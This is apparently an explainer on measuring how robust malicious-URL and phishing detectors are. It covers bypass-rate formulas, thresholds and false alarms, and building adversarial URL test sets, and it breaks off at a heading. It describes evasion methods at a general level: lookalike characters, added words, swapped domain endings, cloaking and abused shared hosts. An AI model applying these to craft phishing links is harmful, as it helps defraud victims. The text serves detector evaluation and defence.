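# Measuring a malicious-URL detector's robustness by its bypass rate

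## What a malicious-URL detector does and what a bypass rate says about it

A malicious-URL detector labels a web address, or URL, as harmful or harmless. Browsers and mail servers run such detectors on links before anyone opens them. Much of the work concerns phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted company to obtain passwords or payment details. The industry association APWG (2026) counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023. Google's Safe Browsing service checks more than 10 billion URLs and files a day and shows users more than 3 million warnings, according to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*.

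Attackers write URLs to get past detectors, so researchers and vendors test detectors on adversarial URLs, which are malicious URLs made or altered so that a detector will label them harmless. They often report the result as a bypass rate, the share of those URLs that the detector labelled harmless. Some authors call it the evasion rate, attack success rate or effectiveness rate, and they do not all compute it in the same way.

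### The parts of a URL and what they cost

Helme, in *urls are hard*, gives an example of a deceptive address:

`https://paypal.com-secure.me/trusted-login/auth?user=scotthelme#approve`

A hurried reader sees PayPal. The address in fact belongs to whoever registered `com-secure.me`.

| Part | In the example | What a change costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme (the protocol) | `https` | Little; certificates are often free |
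| Subdomain | `paypal` | Nothing |
| Domain | `com-secure` | A new registration |
| Top-level domain | `me` | A new registration, at a price that varies with the ending |
| Path (the place on the site) | `/trusted-login/auth` | Nothing |
| Query (values passed to the page) | `user=scotthelme` | Nothing |
| Fragment (a position in the page) | `approve` | Nothing |

Only the domain together with its ending identifies an owner. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display* calls this pair the registrable domain. An attacker can put a bank's name in the subdomain, path, query or fragment because, as the guidelines warn, the site has complete control over those parts.

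The registrable domain costs money, but usually not much. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) matched 14,474 domains registered by phishers with the prices advertised on the day of registration. Prices ranged from $0.78 to $69, and nearly half were $2 or less. According to slides on the project from the RIPE 90 meeting, the mean was $4.71, compared with $8.62 for harmless domains. An attacker with a stolen credit card may pay nothing. The larger burden is having to keep replacing domains, because each one loses its use once it appears on a blocklist.

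Some attackers don't register a domain. They break into an honest site and put their page there, or they open an account with a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), attackers had registered 74% of the 3.1 million phishing domains counted in the year to April 2026. The Center's figures for May to July 2026 put the share at 81%. About a tenth of the 4.25 million attacks in the year to April used a subdomain from a reseller. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) explains that these subdomains appeal to attackers because companies trust base domains such as `pages.dev`, and the attacker's page inherits both that trust and a valid certificate.

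### How detectors reach a verdict

The oldest kind of detector is the blocklist, a database of addresses already found to be malicious. It rarely flags a harmless site, but it cannot flag a URL that nobody has reported yet, as Tian, Yu and colleagues note in *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of the field. Slow updates are a serious weakness. Chrome used to check a list on the user's device that refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes, but most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, according to Google's (2024) announcement of real-time checks.

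A blocklist also needs a rule for which URLs each entry covers. *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026), by a member of Microsoft's Defender team, explains that in SmartScreen, Microsoft's filter, a block on `x.com` may or may not "roll up" to every path and subdomain of `x.com`. If it does, an attacker can't evade the block by changing the path or subdomain and needs a new domain. On a shared host, the same rule would also block every legitimate customer's pages.

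A classifier can judge a URL that no one has seen before. In the usual procedure, described by Tian and colleagues, software turns the URL into a list of numbers *x*, its features. A function *f* then maps *x* to a score. In the simplest case, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, a weighted sum, and a positive score marks the URL as malicious. Training finds the weights *w* that give the smallest total error on a large collection of labeled URLs.

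Hand-designed features describe how the URL's text looks. Sabir, Babar and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors*, built 50 detectors based on published designs. The simplest used 134 counts and ratios, such as the number of special characters or the proportion of digits in the domain name. Others used the frequencies of 60,929 short character sequences. Neural networks such as URLNet and eXpose take the URL's characters directly as input and learn during training which combinations matter.

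All these classifiers can work from text that the attacker wrote. Other systems add evidence that is harder to fake or slower to obtain. Sabir and colleagues gave some of their detectors 15 external features, including the domain's activation and expiry dates, and the lookups took 16 seconds per URL on average. Other systems open the page itself. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) presents a language-model agent that visits the live site, chooses among five tools to gather evidence and gives a verdict with a one-sentence reason. However, *PhishLumos* (2025) examined 6,020 phishing URLs that Japan's incident-response centre had verified by hand, and automated scanners could not retrieve the phishing content for 77.0% of them. These failures include both cloaking, where the server shows an innocent page to any visitor who does not look like a victim, and ordinary access errors, so the 77% overstates deliberate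 evasion.

### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags the URL. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless URLs through a detector at a threshold of 0.5, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious URLs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
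| Harmless URLs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of malicious URLs that the detector flags, here 950/1,000 = 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless URLs that it flags, here 200/10,000 = 2%. Accuracy is the share of all URLs that the detector labels correctly, here 10,750/11,000 = 97.7%.

Suppose the operator now lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the detector flags 980 of the malicious URLs and 600 of the harmless ones. Misses have fallen from 50 to 20 and false alarms have tripled, with no change to the detector itself. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the flagged URLs. *MemoPhishAgent* favours a high detection rate and accepts some false alarms, because outside evaluators check every URL that the agent flags. A browser that warns users directly can tolerate fewer false alarms.

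A low miss rate on its own is therefore easy to get. In tests by Sabir and colleagues, one support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) flagged every adversarial URL, but it also flagged every harmless one.

Some papers report precision, the share of flagged URLs that really are malicious, which takes more care to interpret because it depends on the mix of URLs in the test set. *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection* (2025) gives a rival model, TransURL, a recall of 96.58% and a precision of 82.55% on adversarial URLs, and attributes the low precision to a high false-alarm rate. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 20% if the test set has equal numbers of malicious and harmless URLs, but about 2% if it has ten harmless URLs for each malicious one. The invented detector in the table above has almost exactly the same precision.

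### Why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually measure a detector's accuracy on URLs held out from the collection they trained it on. The result shows how well the detector will do on similar URLs, but an attacker who wants to get past it will look for different ones.

To measure the difference, Sabir and colleagues began with 27,467 legitimate URLs from the 100 websites that phishers imitated most, choosing pages with forms. These were their seed URLs, the originals from which a tester makes adversarial variants. A program then applied 16 kinds of alteration to the domain, path or top-level domain. For example, it changed `store.steampowered.com` to `store.steamp0wered.com`, with a zero for the letter o, and to `store.steampowered-steampowered.com`. The researchers ran 30,000 of the variants through each detector.

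A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) using the 134 simple features had an accuracy of 95.99% on ordinary URLs. It missed 4.81% of ordinary phishing URLs and 85.36% of adversarial ones. The detector with the best accuracy on ordinary URLs, 98.59%, missed 1.41% of ordinary phishing URLs and 39.42% of adversarial ones. Sabir and colleagues attribute the increases to the classifiers having learned how phishing URLs differ from legitimate ones. The program that generated the adversarial URLs made them resemble legitimate ones.

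The detectors' ranking also changed. A logistic regression (a weighted-sum classifier) that also used external features was among the weaker detectors in the ordinary test, at 91.56%, yet it missed only 2.42% of the adversarial URLs. Two problems weigh against deploying it. It flagged 40.99% of the legitimate seed URLs, and the adversarial test domains were unregistered, so the detector had no registration records to look up. Some of the apparent benefit of external features may come from those missing records, which would exist once an attacker bought the domain.

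### What the tester assumes about the attacker

A threat model states what the attacker knows about the detector, can change, can query and can spend. *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, uses the usual terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, a grey-box attacker knows part, and a black-box attacker has no inside knowledge but may still be able to submit URLs and see the verdicts. The attacker in that paper never sees the detector's verdicts. Each adversarial URL must be valid, must contain the target's name or differ from the seed by less than 10% of its length, and must use a domain that is still for sale. The last condition fits an attacker who buys lookalike domains but excludes one who breaks into a legitimate site. The attacker in *MemoPhishAgent* also controls the page's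 text and images and can send the victim through a chain of redirects. A bypass rate measured under one of these threat models does not estimate the rate under the other.

A static test set is a collection of adversarial URLs that the tester fixes in advance and does not adjust to the detector under test. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) took 5,000 legitimate and phishing URLs from its test data and used a program to alter them in five ways. Its detector kept a detection rate of 98.7% under character substitution and 99.3% under tricks with URL encoding, which would put the bypass rate at about 1% in each case. The paper warns that live campaigns may be more sophisticated than its simulated changes. A static set is useful because anyone can run it again on another detector or on next year's version, but its difficulty depends on how its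 URLs were made. Sabir and colleagues also used a static set, and 39% of its URLs got past a detector with excellent accuracy on ordinary test data. We cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether the gap between 1% and 39% comes from how the URLs were made, the detectors or the thresholds.

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the detector or its outputs. The simplest version submits a variant, sees it fail and tries another. Sabir, Babar and Gaire describe DeepPhish, an attack that selects the past phishing URLs that did best against one detector and trains a neural network to generate similar ones. Attackers also adapt outside the laboratory. Nosyk and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that spammers moved to other top-level domains when the `.cn` registry tightened its checks and raised its minimum price from about $0.15 to $10. A persistent attacker can have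 a large chance of success even when the bypass rate per URL is small. If each new variant had an independent 1.3% chance of passing, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 73% chance of getting at least one through. Real tries are not independent, so the true probability could be much higher or lower.

A bypass rate of x% means that x% of one set of adversarial URLs got past one version of a detector at one threshold. People who ask for the number usually want to learn more from it. A buyer wants to know which of two products will hold up better, and a security team wants to know how many phishing links will reach its staff next month. Others read a rising rate as a sign that some group of attackers has become more skilled. Each of these conclusions requires more information, including the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, where the URLs came from, how many of them are near-copies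 of one another, and what the attacker could try and with what resources.

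## Defining the rate and fixing the detector's threshold

A bypass rate is a fraction, and authors disagree about what belongs on the top of it and what belongs underneath. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 malicious URLs through a detector, makes one altered version of each, and runs the altered versions through the same detector at the same threshold, with these invented results:

| | Altered version flagged | Altered version passes | Total |
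|---|---|---|---|
| Original caught | 710 | 190 | 900 |
| Original missed | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

A URL "passes" if the detector labels it harmless. The raw bypass rate is the share of all altered URLs that pass, here 280/1,000 = 28%. The conditional bypass rate is the share that pass among altered URLs whose originals the detector had caught, here 190/900 = 21.1%. The detection rate falls from 90% on the originals to 72% on the altered URLs, a drop of 18 percentage points. These three measures and three others in use have the following formulas.

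| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bypass rate | passing adversarial URLs ÷ all adversarial URLs | What share of this set gets through? |
| Conditional bypass rate | passing URLs with a caught seed ÷ all adversarial URLs with a caught seed | How often does the alteration free a URL that the detector had caught? |
| Per-seed bypass rate | caught seeds with at least one passing variant ÷ all caught seeds | For how many caught URLs does a passing version exist among those tried? |
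| Engine evasion rate | (engines flagging the original − engines flagging the variant) ÷ engines flagging the original | By what share does the number of products that flag this sample fall? |
| Fall in detection rate | detection rate before − detection rate after | How much detection does the alteration remove, on balance? |
| Fall in accuracy or Matthews correlation | score before − score after | How much worse does the detector label the whole test set, harmless URLs included? |

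### Raw and conditional rates

The raw rate suits a test set that represents the URLs an attacker would send, because it does not depend on the originals. In the earlier version of their study, Sabir and colleagues computed their success rate this way, as one minus the detector's accuracy on the adversarial URLs. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) likewise divides the number of evasive files by the number of all files submitted to the classifier. But a raw rate does not isolate the effect of the alteration. In the example, 90 of the 280 passing URLs came from originals that the detector had already missed.

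In *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, Kozák and Jureček (2023) altered 2,000 malware files with five different programs and submitted the results to leading antivirus products. When they computed each product's evasion rate, they excluded the files that the product had already missed in their original form. *PhantomCall* (2026), which describes another attack on malware detectors, applies the same restriction.

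The two rates are connected by

raw rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *m*

where *d* is the detection rate on the originals, *c* is the conditional rate, and *m* is the share of altered versions that pass when the detector had missed the original. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.211 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.28. A paper that reports only *d* = 90% and *c* = 21.1% leaves the raw rate anywhere between 19% and 29%.

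The fall in detection can be calculated from the raw rate and *d*, so it adds no information once we know both. In the example, 28% missed after alteration minus 10% missed before gives a fall of 18 points. The fall is also a net figure, combining 190 URLs that were caught before alteration but missed after it with 10 that were missed before but caught after. If 280 URLs had gone from caught to missed and all 100 of the earlier misses had been caught, the raw rate and the fall would be the same, but the conditional rate would be 31.1%.

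The conditional rate assumes that the seeds are malicious, but Sabir and colleagues started from legitimate URLs, so their detectors had no malicious seeds to catch. The corresponding check for a legitimate seed is whether the detector correctly passed it. Among the traditional classifiers, those using simple counts and ratios had the lowest average bypass rate, 58.58%, but they also flagged 40% of the legitimate seeds, so Sabir and colleagues concluded that the result could not be trusted. If every seed had the same number of variants, and no variants of the flagged seeds passed, then 97.6% of the variants of the correctly passed seeds bypassed the detectors.

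Some authors count harmless samples as well. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) defines its attack success rate as the share of correctly classified samples, malicious or harmless, that the classifier gets wrong after alteration. It gives a separate "evasion" rate for attack traffic alone. The two rates could differ widely for URLs. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 500 malicious and 500 harmless URLs. If alteration makes it miss 100 of the malicious ones and flag 10 of the harmless ones, the first rate is 11% and the second is 20%.

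A mixed test set can also hide a high bypass rate. CURL-IP, the detector from *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection*, missed 6.41% of the malicious URLs in its adversarial test. The dataset for that test contained 40,000 ordinary malicious URLs and 40,000 adversarial ones. If the test kept those proportions, the bypass rate on the adversarial half could be as high as 12.8%.

### Comparing two detectors

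A conditional rate can make the worse detector look more robust. Call the detector in the example A, and suppose that detector B catches only 500 of the 1,000 originals. After alteration, 50 of those 500 get past B, as do 450 of the other 500. B's conditional rate is 10%, less than half of A's 21.1%, but its raw rate is 50%. B's conditional rate is low because B catches only the most blatant URLs, which are hard to disguise.

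Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) met this problem in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* when they compared nine versions of a Windows malware detector. They attacked only the files that all nine versions caught at the given false-alarm rate, so every version's bypass rate had the same denominator. In our example, suppose A also catches B's 500 URLs and 40 of their altered versions get past A. The bypass rates are then 8% for A and 10% for B.

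The drawback of this remedy is that the weakest detector largely determines which files remain, and these tend to be easy to detect. Li and colleagues were left with 54 to 541 files per test, although each month's collection contained more than 1,200. Adding another weak detector would shrink the set again and could change every detector's bypass rate. Li and colleagues therefore also reported each version's detection rate on all the unaltered malware, which readers need to notice a detector like B.

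The nine sets of results in Kozák and Jureček's study do not share a denominator in this way. Their best single program had an evasion rate of 2.15% against one product and 34.48% against another. That gap is too wide to dismiss, but a difference of one or two points between products could come from the files each had missed at the start.

### Counting variants or counting seeds

Testers often make several variants of each seed URL. Suppose the tester makes 10 variants of each of the 900 caught URLs, and 1,170 of the 9,000 variants pass the detector. The bypass rate per variant is 13%. The passing variants come from 540 seeds, so the bypass rate per seed is 540/900 = 60%.

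The per-variant rate describes a variant picked at random. The per-seed rate describes an attacker who can send all ten variants of a seed or find out which one works. We cannot calculate either rate from the other. If the 1,170 passing variants were as concentrated as possible, they would all come from 117 seeds, and the per-seed rate would be 13%. If they were as spread out as possible, all 900 seeds would have at least one, and the rate would be 100%. If each variant passed independently with the same 13% probability, the per-seed rate would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%. The example's rate of 60% is lower, which means that some seeds are easier to disguise than others.

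A per-seed rate also depends on the number of variants tried, since trying more can raise the rate but not lower it. Li and colleagues used an attack called MalGuise, which searches for a working alteration in up to six rounds of 40 attempts and stops when the detector's score drops below the threshold. It succeeded on 13% of files on average against the undefended detector. Because this per-seed rate allows up to 240 attempts per file, it indicates a much more robust detector than a 13% per-variant rate would, if the attempts are comparable.

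Some papers report the attack's effort along with its bypass rate. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* gives the average number of queries needed to find a successful alteration, and *PhantomCall* gives the number of successful samples produced per hour. An average over successes leaves out the seeds on which the attack failed, so it can understate the effort an attack takes.

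### Scanning engines, accuracy and correlation

VirusTotal runs a submitted file or URL through dozens of security products. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *MalFox*, used it to measure how many products an altered malware file escaped. If 60 products flag the original and 25 flag the altered file, the file's evasive rate is (60 − 25)/60 = 58.3%. They calculated this rate for each file over 82 products, and the average was 56.2%.

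We can infer little about any one product from this rate. An average of 56.2% could mean that most engines miss about half the files, or that half the engines miss nearly all of them. The average also gives each engine equal weight, although engines can share technology. Kozák and Jureček selected ten products but listed only nine, because two from the same company returned identical results.

*MalFox* also shows why a metric's name has to come with its formula. Its "accuracy" of 99.0% is the share of adversarial files that its own trained classifier mislabelled, which is a raw bypass rate. The 56.8% decrease in VirusTotal detection reported in its abstract is a relative change. The average detection rate fell from 68.8% to 29.7%, a drop of 39.1 percentage points, or 56.8% of the starting value. Relative changes can become very large when the starting value is small. Kozák and Jureček raised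 the evasion rate against one product by 8,650%, from 0.11% to roughly 10%, by running a second alteration program after the first.

A fall in accuracy depends on how many harmless URLs the tester included. The Matthews correlation has the same weakness, though to a smaller degree. It summarises all four outcomes in one number, which is 1 for perfect labelling and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

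TP and FN are the malicious URLs caught and missed, and TN and FP are the harmless URLs passed and flagged. Suppose the detector in the first example flags 1% of harmless URLs, both before and after the attack:

| Harmless URLs in the test | Accuracy, before and after | Matthews correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94.5%, 85.5% | 0.89, 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 98.9%, 98.7% | 0.65, 0.54 |

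Both rows use the same attack and the same detector. With 100,000 harmless URLs, accuracy barely changes, even though the attack nearly triples the number of misses.

### Why a bypass rate needs a false-alarm rate

CURL-IP's adversarial test also covered TransURL and another detector, URLBERT. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit together only if the test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless URLs, which gives these error rates:

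| Detector | Malicious URLs missed | Harmless URLs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| URLBERT | 3.15% | about 60% |
| TransURL | 3.42% | about 20% |
| CURL-IP | 6.41% | about 6% |

Of the three detectors, the one that missed the fewest malicious URLs flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Ranking the detectors by misses reverses their ranking by false alarms. The test did not hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so we cannot tell which detector would do best if those rates were equal.

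Browser makers do hold it fixed. Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues (2021), in *URLTran*, explain that the manufacturer first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and then looks for a model that detects more phishing at that rate. They trained a neural network, URLTran, on URLs that users of Microsoft's browsers had visited in the summer of 2019. Their test set had 8,742 phishing URLs and 1,775,413 harmless ones, and they compared the detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%:

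| Detector | Accuracy | Detection rate at 0.01% false alarms | Phishing URLs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| URLTran, best version | 99.67% | 86.80% | 1,154 |
| URLNet | 99.45% | 71.20% | 2,518 |
| Texception | 99.66% | 52.15% | 4,183 |

Texception's accuracy is almost equal to URLTran's, but at the chosen false-alarm rate it missed more than three times as many phishing URLs. A program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.51% on this test set, higher than URLNet's.

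On a million harmless URLs a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means 100 false alarms, and a rate of 1% means 10,000. The effect on users depends on how rare phishing is. In the Microsoft data, about one URL in 50,000 was phishing, so a million visits would include about 20 phishing URLs. At URLTran's operating point, the browser would show about 17 correct warnings and 100 wrong ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, even a detector that caught all 20 would show 10,000 wrong warnings. For half of all warnings to be correct at URLTran's detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.002%.

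*PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing pages for testing detectors, includes test sets in which phishing makes up between 0.05% and 5% of the pages. As phishing became rarer, some models lost more precision than others. Comparing detectors on a test set with equal numbers of phishing and harmless pages may therefore lead to the wrong choice for a browser.

Lowering the threshold can greatly reduce the share of attacks a detector misses. *WebGuard++* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that reads both the URL and the page. On unaltered phishing sites, it missed 31.5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 20.6% at 0.1%, 4.9% at 1% and 0.7% at 10%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern under attack. With one of their defences, the attack succeeded on 40% of files at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. Their set of commonly caught files also changed with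 the threshold, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole difference.

For a fixed set of adversarial URLs, lowering the threshold cannot raise the raw rate. It can raise the conditional rate, which makes the detector look less robust even though it is stricter on every URL. For example, a lower threshold might let detector A catch 980 of the 1,000 originals instead of 900. The 80 new catches are borderline, so slight alterations get most of them through again. If 258 altered URLs now pass, 238 of them from caught originals, the raw rate falls from 28% to 25.8%, while the conditional rate rises from 21.1% to 24.3%.

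The most informative way to report the trade-off is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Maneriker and colleagues drew one for URLTran on ordinary URLs and another on a test set that included adversarial URLs, made by replacing a character in the domain with a lookalike or by putting hyphens between its words. The second curve was well below the first at low false-alarm rates. After they trained URLTran on the same kinds of alteration, it did better than the original had done on ordinary URLs, though this result covers only alterations of the kinds it was trained on.

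### Choosing the threshold before the test

To set a threshold for a given false-alarm rate, the tester scores harmless URLs and ranks the scores from highest to lowest. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which compares detectors for attacks on AI agents, gives an exact rule for choosing the threshold. With *n* harmless cases and a maximum false-alarm rate of *p*, the threshold is the score in position *pn*, rounded down, and the detector flags only cases that score strictly higher. For URLTran's 1,775,413 harmless URLs and a maximum rate of 0.01%, the threshold is the 177th highest score, which allows at most 176 false alarms.

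That study set its thresholds on the same cases it used for its results, so it calls them descriptive. The rule guarantees the false-alarm ceiling only on the URLs used to set the threshold. The false-alarm rate may be higher on new URLs, in which case a detection rate measured on the original URLs is too favourable.

It is better to set the threshold on separate data. *MechAudit-40* (2026), an evaluation plan for detecting attacks on language models, fits its thresholds on a calibration set and freezes them before scoring the final attacks. *CyberCane* (2026), which concerns phishing email, sets thresholds using only the legitimate mail in its validation data, then reports the false-alarm rate on new mail next to the detection rate. It also tries two stricter settings to find out whether that much caution is enough. One aims for a quarter of the permitted false alarms, and the other sets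 the threshold at the highest score of any legitimate validation message. A bypass rate should be reported with both the false-alarm rate the tester aimed for and the rate the detector had on new URLs.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless URLs. The main *WebGuard++* test had 1,010, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.099%. The result at "0.01%" can only be the detection rate with no false alarms, and zero among 1,010 is weak evidence that the true rate is as low as 0.01%. The second test had 117 harmless sites, and every detector in it has the same detection rate at 0.01% as at 0.1%. *MechAudit-40* permits a result at 0.1% only if there are enough harmless cases to support it, and otherwise requires authors to mark the figure as unreported.

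Results at very low false-alarm rates can also be unstable. On unaltered URLs, CURL-IP's detection rate at a 0.01% false-alarm rate was 1.6% after training on 100,000 URLs, 54.8% after 300,000, 47.1% after 400,000 and 92.6% after training on the full set. Its accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.2%. *URL2Graph++* (2025) reports a detection rate of 17.39% at the same false-alarm rate for a detector trained on 6,400 URLs. CURL-IP's 92.6% does not apply to its adversarial test, where the false-alarm rate was about 6%.

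Some detectors, such as blocklists and fixed rules, give only a yes or a no, so they have no threshold to adjust. The tester can only report their detection rate and false-alarm rate as a pair. In the study of AI agents, one rule-based scanner flagged 15.9% of malicious sessions and 16.3% of harmless ones, so its flags carried almost no information about whether a session was malicious.

Checking how a paper calculated its false-alarm rate can also reveal errors. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* reports a rate of 1.26% and calls it operationally acceptable. It divides 294 false alarms by the 23,353 harmless URLs that the detector passed, instead of by all the harmless URLs, which would give 1.24%. The error is trivial here, but even the corrected rate would cause about 12,400 false alarms on a million harmless URLs. Allowing so many false alarms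 may partly explain the paper's detection rates of around 99% on altered URLs, which we cannot compare with results at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic also holds only if nobody is trying to cause false alarms. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless programs so that detectors would label them malicious, and this worked about as well as disguising malware. An operator who responded by raising the threshold would let more malicious samples through.

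### What to freeze and record

The tester should fix the detector's configuration before submitting the first adversarial URL and record enough of it for someone else to repeat the test.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, training data and date of last retraining | A retrained model gives different scores, so the old threshold may give a different false-alarm rate |
| Threshold, with the intended and measured false-alarm rates | A lower threshold improves the raw rate at the cost of more false alarms |
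| Blocklists and allowlists, their date and their matching rule | A list that blocks whole domains catches every variant on a listed domain, and a later copy may include the test URLs themselves |
| Page fetching, on or off, and how the detector treats a failed fetch | A detector that flags unreachable pages will catch every invented URL, because there is no page behind it |
| External lookups, such as domain registration records | An unregistered test domain has no record, while a real attacker's domain would |
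| The formula, the number of variants per seed and the number of seeds caught | Without them a reader cannot tell a rate of 13% from one of 60% |
| The parts of the system under test | A URL that passes one component may be stopped by another |

Retraining matters most in tests that run for weeks. Li and colleagues retrained their malware detector on each month's files, tested it on the following month's, and reset the threshold each time. If the tester lets the detector update during a test, the bypass rate combines results from different versions of the detector and doesn't measure the robustness of any single version.

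Many published rates are for a single component. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* describes a system with a blocklist in front of its classifier, but its count of 12 missed phishing URLs among 23,524 is for the classifier alone. If a system blocks a URL when any component flags it, its bypass rate cannot exceed that of its best component, and is lower the less the components' misses overlap. For example, if a URL classifier passes 28% of adversarial URLs and a page analyser passes 30%, the system would pass 8.4% if their misses were independent, and 28% if every URL that got past the classifier also got past the analyser. The system also raises a false alarm whenever any component does, so components with false-alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.02% give it a rate between 0.02% and 0.03%.

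Only a test of the complete system can show where it falls within those ranges, and such tests are harder to run well. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) reports on the pipeline's components separately. The stage that combines their evidence caught all the fresh phishing but only 74.7% of a set of subtle lures on generic domains, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3% on ordinary harmless cases. The paper gives an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.914 for the whole system. It cautions that this test used stand-ins for some inputs, that the models may have seen some of the phishing examples in training, and that the threshold still needs recalibrating.

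## Building a set of adversarial URLs that real attackers could use

Once the detector and its threshold are fixed, the tester needs URLs to test it on. Nobody has a complete list of the URLs that attackers would send, so testers usually write a program to generate some. They decide which seed URLs to start from, which changes to make, how many variants to keep and which to discard as unusable. These decisions alone can change the bypass rate by tens of percentage points.

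URLBUG, the program Sabir and colleagues wrote for their tests, illustrates all four decisions. It trains no model and produces a URL in about 23 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It also works without access to any detector, so every detector is tested on URLs made in the same way, and none has influenced which URLs are in the set. The drawback is that an attacker who can see a detector's verdicts and keep only the URLs that get through may achieve a much higher bypass rate than the one measured.

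### Choosing the seeds

A tester can alter phishing URLs that the detector caught, which shows whether the changes get a known attack past it. The tester can also alter legitimate URLs to see whether the detector can tell an imitation from the original.

For their legitimate seeds, Sabir and colleagues chose pages with forms because phishers mostly use forms to collect personal information. The set included PayPal's sign-up page but not its general page for businesses. In the earlier version of the study, variants of these pages' URLs got past traditional classifiers 66.89% of the time on average, compared with 25.69% for URLs that DeepPhish generated from phishing seeds. Sabir and colleagues say this is because their variants resemble the legitimate target, while DeepPhish's URLs still resemble phishing URLs.

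The success rate also depends on which brand the URLs imitate. It averaged about 66% for variants of the 100 most imitated sites and 85% for variants of 107 less popular targets, such as the shopping sites Wish and Officeworks. The gap was widest between individual brands. Two of three detectors missed fewer than 5% of the Netflix variants, but all three missed more than 94% of the Wish variants.

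Detectors appear to protect famous brands partly because they treat the brands' names as suspicious, even in genuine URLs. They learn this from phishing collections, which contain many URLs that name Netflix or PayPal. Of 400 genuine URLs from popular targets, the neural network eXpose flagged 50% and URLNet flagged 20%. Every detector flagged Netflix's real login page. A low bypass rate on famous brands is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester also reports how often the detector flags the brands' own pages.

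### Choosing the changes and the number of variants

URLBUG's 16 methods of change (the study's list of examples has 17) fall into three types, which Sabir and colleagues call domain, path and top-level-domain adversaries. The later version of the study gives the median share of variants missed across its 50 detectors:

| Part changed | Kind of change | Example, from `store.steampowered.com` | Median share missed |
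|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | A small edit to the characters | `store.steaampowered.com` | Over 90% for most methods |
| Domain | An added or repeated word | `store.ai-assisted-steampowered.com` | 38% to 87%, depending on the method |
| Path | A new domain, with the brand's name or a new file type in the path | `store.steampowered-operated.com/steampowered` | 69% |
| Top-level domain | A different ending | `store.steampowered.in.rs` | 52% |

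The result for the top-level domain reflects the testers' choice of replacements, which they took from a list of endings already known for abuse. The detectors had probably seen many of these endings in training, but an attacker could choose one with a better reputation.

A single bypass rate for the whole set depends on how many variants of each kind the set contains. Suppose a detector misses 95% of variants with a small character edit and 38% of those with an added word. Its bypass rate is 89% if the set has nine character edits for every added word, and 44% if the proportions are reversed. Each figure is correct for its set, but it describes real attackers only if they use the same mixture.

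Unless someone chooses the mixture of URLs deliberately, the structure of the generating program determines it. URLBUG produced 1,742,242 valid URLs from 27,467 seeds, or about 63 per seed. These URLs had only 34,441 different host names, an average of 51 URLs for each. The number of variants also grows with the number of pages that have forms, so brands with large websites get more weight. The 30,000 URLs in the main test imitated at most 100 brands, an average of at least 300 URLs per brand.

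Testing more variants of one brand makes the estimate for that brand more precise but adds little information about other brands. The tester can control the mix by drawing equal numbers of URLs for each brand and each kind of change, then publishing the separate bypass rates. A reader who knows which brands and changes a particular attacker favors can weight those rates to match.

### Checking that an attacker could use the URL

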